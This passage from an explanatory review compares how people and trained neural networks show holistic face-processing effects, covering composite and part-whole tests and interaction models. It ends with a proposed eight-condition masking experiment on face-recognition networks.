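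- Logan and colleagues themselves found no benefit at all. They measured how much two simplified faces had to differ before people could tell them apart. With the nose, mouth, eyes and eyebrows together, the necessary difference was 2.41 times that for a full face. With the nose alone it was 2.12 times.

The experiments differ in ways that may explain some of this. Shen and Palmeri's combined features also varied in position. An isolated nose has no position relative to the eyes, so the combination may have contained information that the separate parts lacked. People could then do better with the combination without having any special way of combining the parts. Logan and colleagues used artificial faces without colour or skin texture and tested only four people, one of whom was an author.

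People also became worse at judging a single feature when it appeared inside an unchanging face, so the rest of the face affected their judgment. Yet they performed no better with several features together than with the best single feature. Interference and synergy are evidently separate, so a test that detects one may not detect the other.

The traditional tests don't seem to measure a single ability either. In *Task-specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences* (2026), people with better memory for faces showed stronger part-whole effects but not stronger composite effects, and a statistical analysis placed the two effects in separate groups. This fits the psychologist Bruno Rossion's remark, quoted in *Facilitation and interference are asymmetric in holistic face processing*, that most of the evidence shows only that the features of a face are interdependent.

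### What networks do on the same tests

In *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, Akbari and Dobs (2025) gave a version of the composite test to three networks with the same structure. They trained one to identify 1,714 people and another to recognise 423 kinds of object, and left the third untrained. For each layer, they measured the similarity between two images with the same top half and different bottom halves, both with the halves aligned and with them misaligned. A composite effect means that the two images are less similar when their halves are aligned.

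Only the face-trained network showed the effect for faces. It was strongest in the later layers, and turning the faces upside down disrupted it, as it does in people. Abstract line patterns produced an effect in both trained networks, at earlier layers and regardless of orientation. *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* also describes a composite effect for faces that appears only in the last layer of a model.

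These results show that training on faces changes how a network responds to combined halves, but they don't prove that the halves interact. Suppose a template is a plain sum of a top half, (1, 0, 0), and a bottom half, which is (0, 1, 0) in one image and (0, 0, 1) in the other. The two aligned images have a cosine similarity of 0.50. If the network responds only half as strongly to a bottom half that is out of place, the misaligned images have a similarity of 0.80, which is a large composite effect without any interactions in the template. A network trained on intact faces could well respond less to a displaced chin.

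Tan and Poggio (2014) modeled a possible mechanism in *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing*. They simulated 1,000 units that each compare the image with a stored piece of a face. When the pieces were large enough to include several facial parts, the model showed both a composite effect and a part-whole effect. With pieces about the size of an eye or nose, the composite effect disappeared and the part-whole effect shrank, even though the small pieces together covered the whole face.

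Even a single unit with a large piece could show the composite effect, although the piece covered less than half of the face. Tan and Poggio conclude that "holistic" may be a misleading word, since nothing in the model represents the face as an indivisible whole. To produce the effect, a unit's piece only has to include parts of both halves. Convolutional networks also combine information over larger areas in their later layers, which may be why the effect for faces appears late in the network that Akbari and Dobs trained.

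The clearest connection with interaction effects comes from an experiment without faces. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Face-like holistic Processing in Non-Face Stimuli*, taught people and networks to sort patterns of symbols into two groups. One distance in each pattern was long or short, and another was wide or narrow. If long and wide count as +1 and short and narrow as −1, the rule is

group = first distance × second distance

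where a result of +1 means the first group and −1 the second. Neither distance alone says anything about the group, so no sum of separate contributions can follow the rule. In the control task, each pattern had two symbols typical of its own group and one typical of the other. Here an additive rule is enough, because the two symbols outvote the one.

After about half an hour of training, the 20 people included in the analysis were slower on part-whole, composite, misaligned and upside-down versions of the patterns that required both distances. In the control task, they were not reliably slower on these versions. The researchers then trained 20 copies of a ResNet-18 on each task. The networks that had to combine distances showed all four effects. Those trained on the control task showed weaker inversion and misalignment effects, and reversed part-whole and composite effects.

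So a task that can be solved only through an interaction produces the usual signs of holistic processing in both people and networks. Those signs are weaker evidence that a system relies on interactions, because the additive template also shows a composite effect. Identifying real faces also differs from this task. A nose or a mouth alone gives some information about identity, so a network trained on faces doesn't have to rely only on interactions.

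### An experiment with eight conditions

None of these tests replaces the direct measurement, which for the nose, eyes and mouth requires testing all eight combinations of visible and hidden regions with the same photograph, mask outlines and filler. Santos and colleagues recorded four of the eight: the complete face and the three versions with one region hidden. A surgical-mask test covers only two and also hides parts of the cheeks and chin.

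Both eyes should be treated as one region, because if only one is hidden, the network may use the other instead. Whether to hide the eyebrows with them should be decided in advance, since the eyebrows mattered so much to the network that Zhang and colleagues trained. If they stay visible, the experiment measures the effect of the eyes alone. The skin, hair and background should also stay visible in every condition, so that the image still resembles a photograph of a face even when all three regions are hidden. The starting score is then the score of a face with three gaps, and the effects describe what the regions add to that face.

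The investigator masks one photograph and compares it with an unmasked photograph of the same person taken on another occasion. Write s(N), s(E) and s(M) for the similarity with only the nose, the eyes or the mouth visible, s(NE) for the nose and eyes, and s(0) for none of the three. The eight scores then answer these questions:

| Question | Calculation |
|---|---|
| What does the nose add in each context? | s(N) − s(0), s(NE) − s(E), s(NM) − s(M) and s(NEM) − s(EM) |
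| Do the eyes and mouth interact when the nose is hidden? | s(EM) − s(E) − s(M) + s(0) |
| Do they interact when the nose is visible? | s(NEM) − s(NE) − s(NM) + s(N) |
| Is there a three-way effect? | the previous result minus the one before it |

If the four rises from adding the nose agree to within the noise, the nose counts independently of the eyes and mouth. If s(E) and s(M) are no higher than s(0) but s(EM) is clearly higher, the eyes and mouth count only together. A trained network may well fall between these patterns, and the table would show by how much.

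The calculation should use the similarity rather than the number of correct matches, since match counts in the swapping and masking experiments can create an appearance of synergy. For an identification network, the investigator would record both the probability and the log-odds. At least two fillers are necessary, such as the colour of the surrounding skin and the matching part of an average face. An interaction that changes sign with the filler or the scale is weak evidence about the network.

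Two controls would help interpret the results. One repeats the procedure with masks of the same shapes in random positions, as Zhang and colleagues did for single features. The other compares the same eight images with a photograph of a stranger. If the eyes and mouth have a similar interaction effect in that comparison, the effect comes from the network's general response to gaps or from the division in the cosine formula, not from evidence about the person.

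Investigators should calculate the effects for each photograph before averaging, and report them with their spread, because an interaction that is positive for some people and negative for others could average to zero. This is a real possibility because heat maps differ between people. To estimate the uncertainty, they should resample by person instead of by photograph, since photographs of the same person are not independent.

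The experiment would require little computation. With two fillers, each photograph needs 15 versions, because the complete face is the same for both. Ten photographs of each of 1,000 people would take 150,000 runs of the network, plus those for the reference photographs and controls. Treating the left and right eyes as separate regions would double the number of combinations to 16 and test whether the eyes can replace each other, as the VOIDFace results suggest.

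The same plan would resolve the doubt about the swapped faces. The investigator would replace the nose, eyes and mouth with a donor's instead of hiding them, testing all eight combinations once with the recipient's skin and once with the donor's. The score would be the edited face's similarity to the donor minus its similarity to the recipient. If replacing each part or the skin changes this score by a fixed amount, whatever else is replaced, synergy is not needed to explain the jump from 1.12 to 37.80 per cent.
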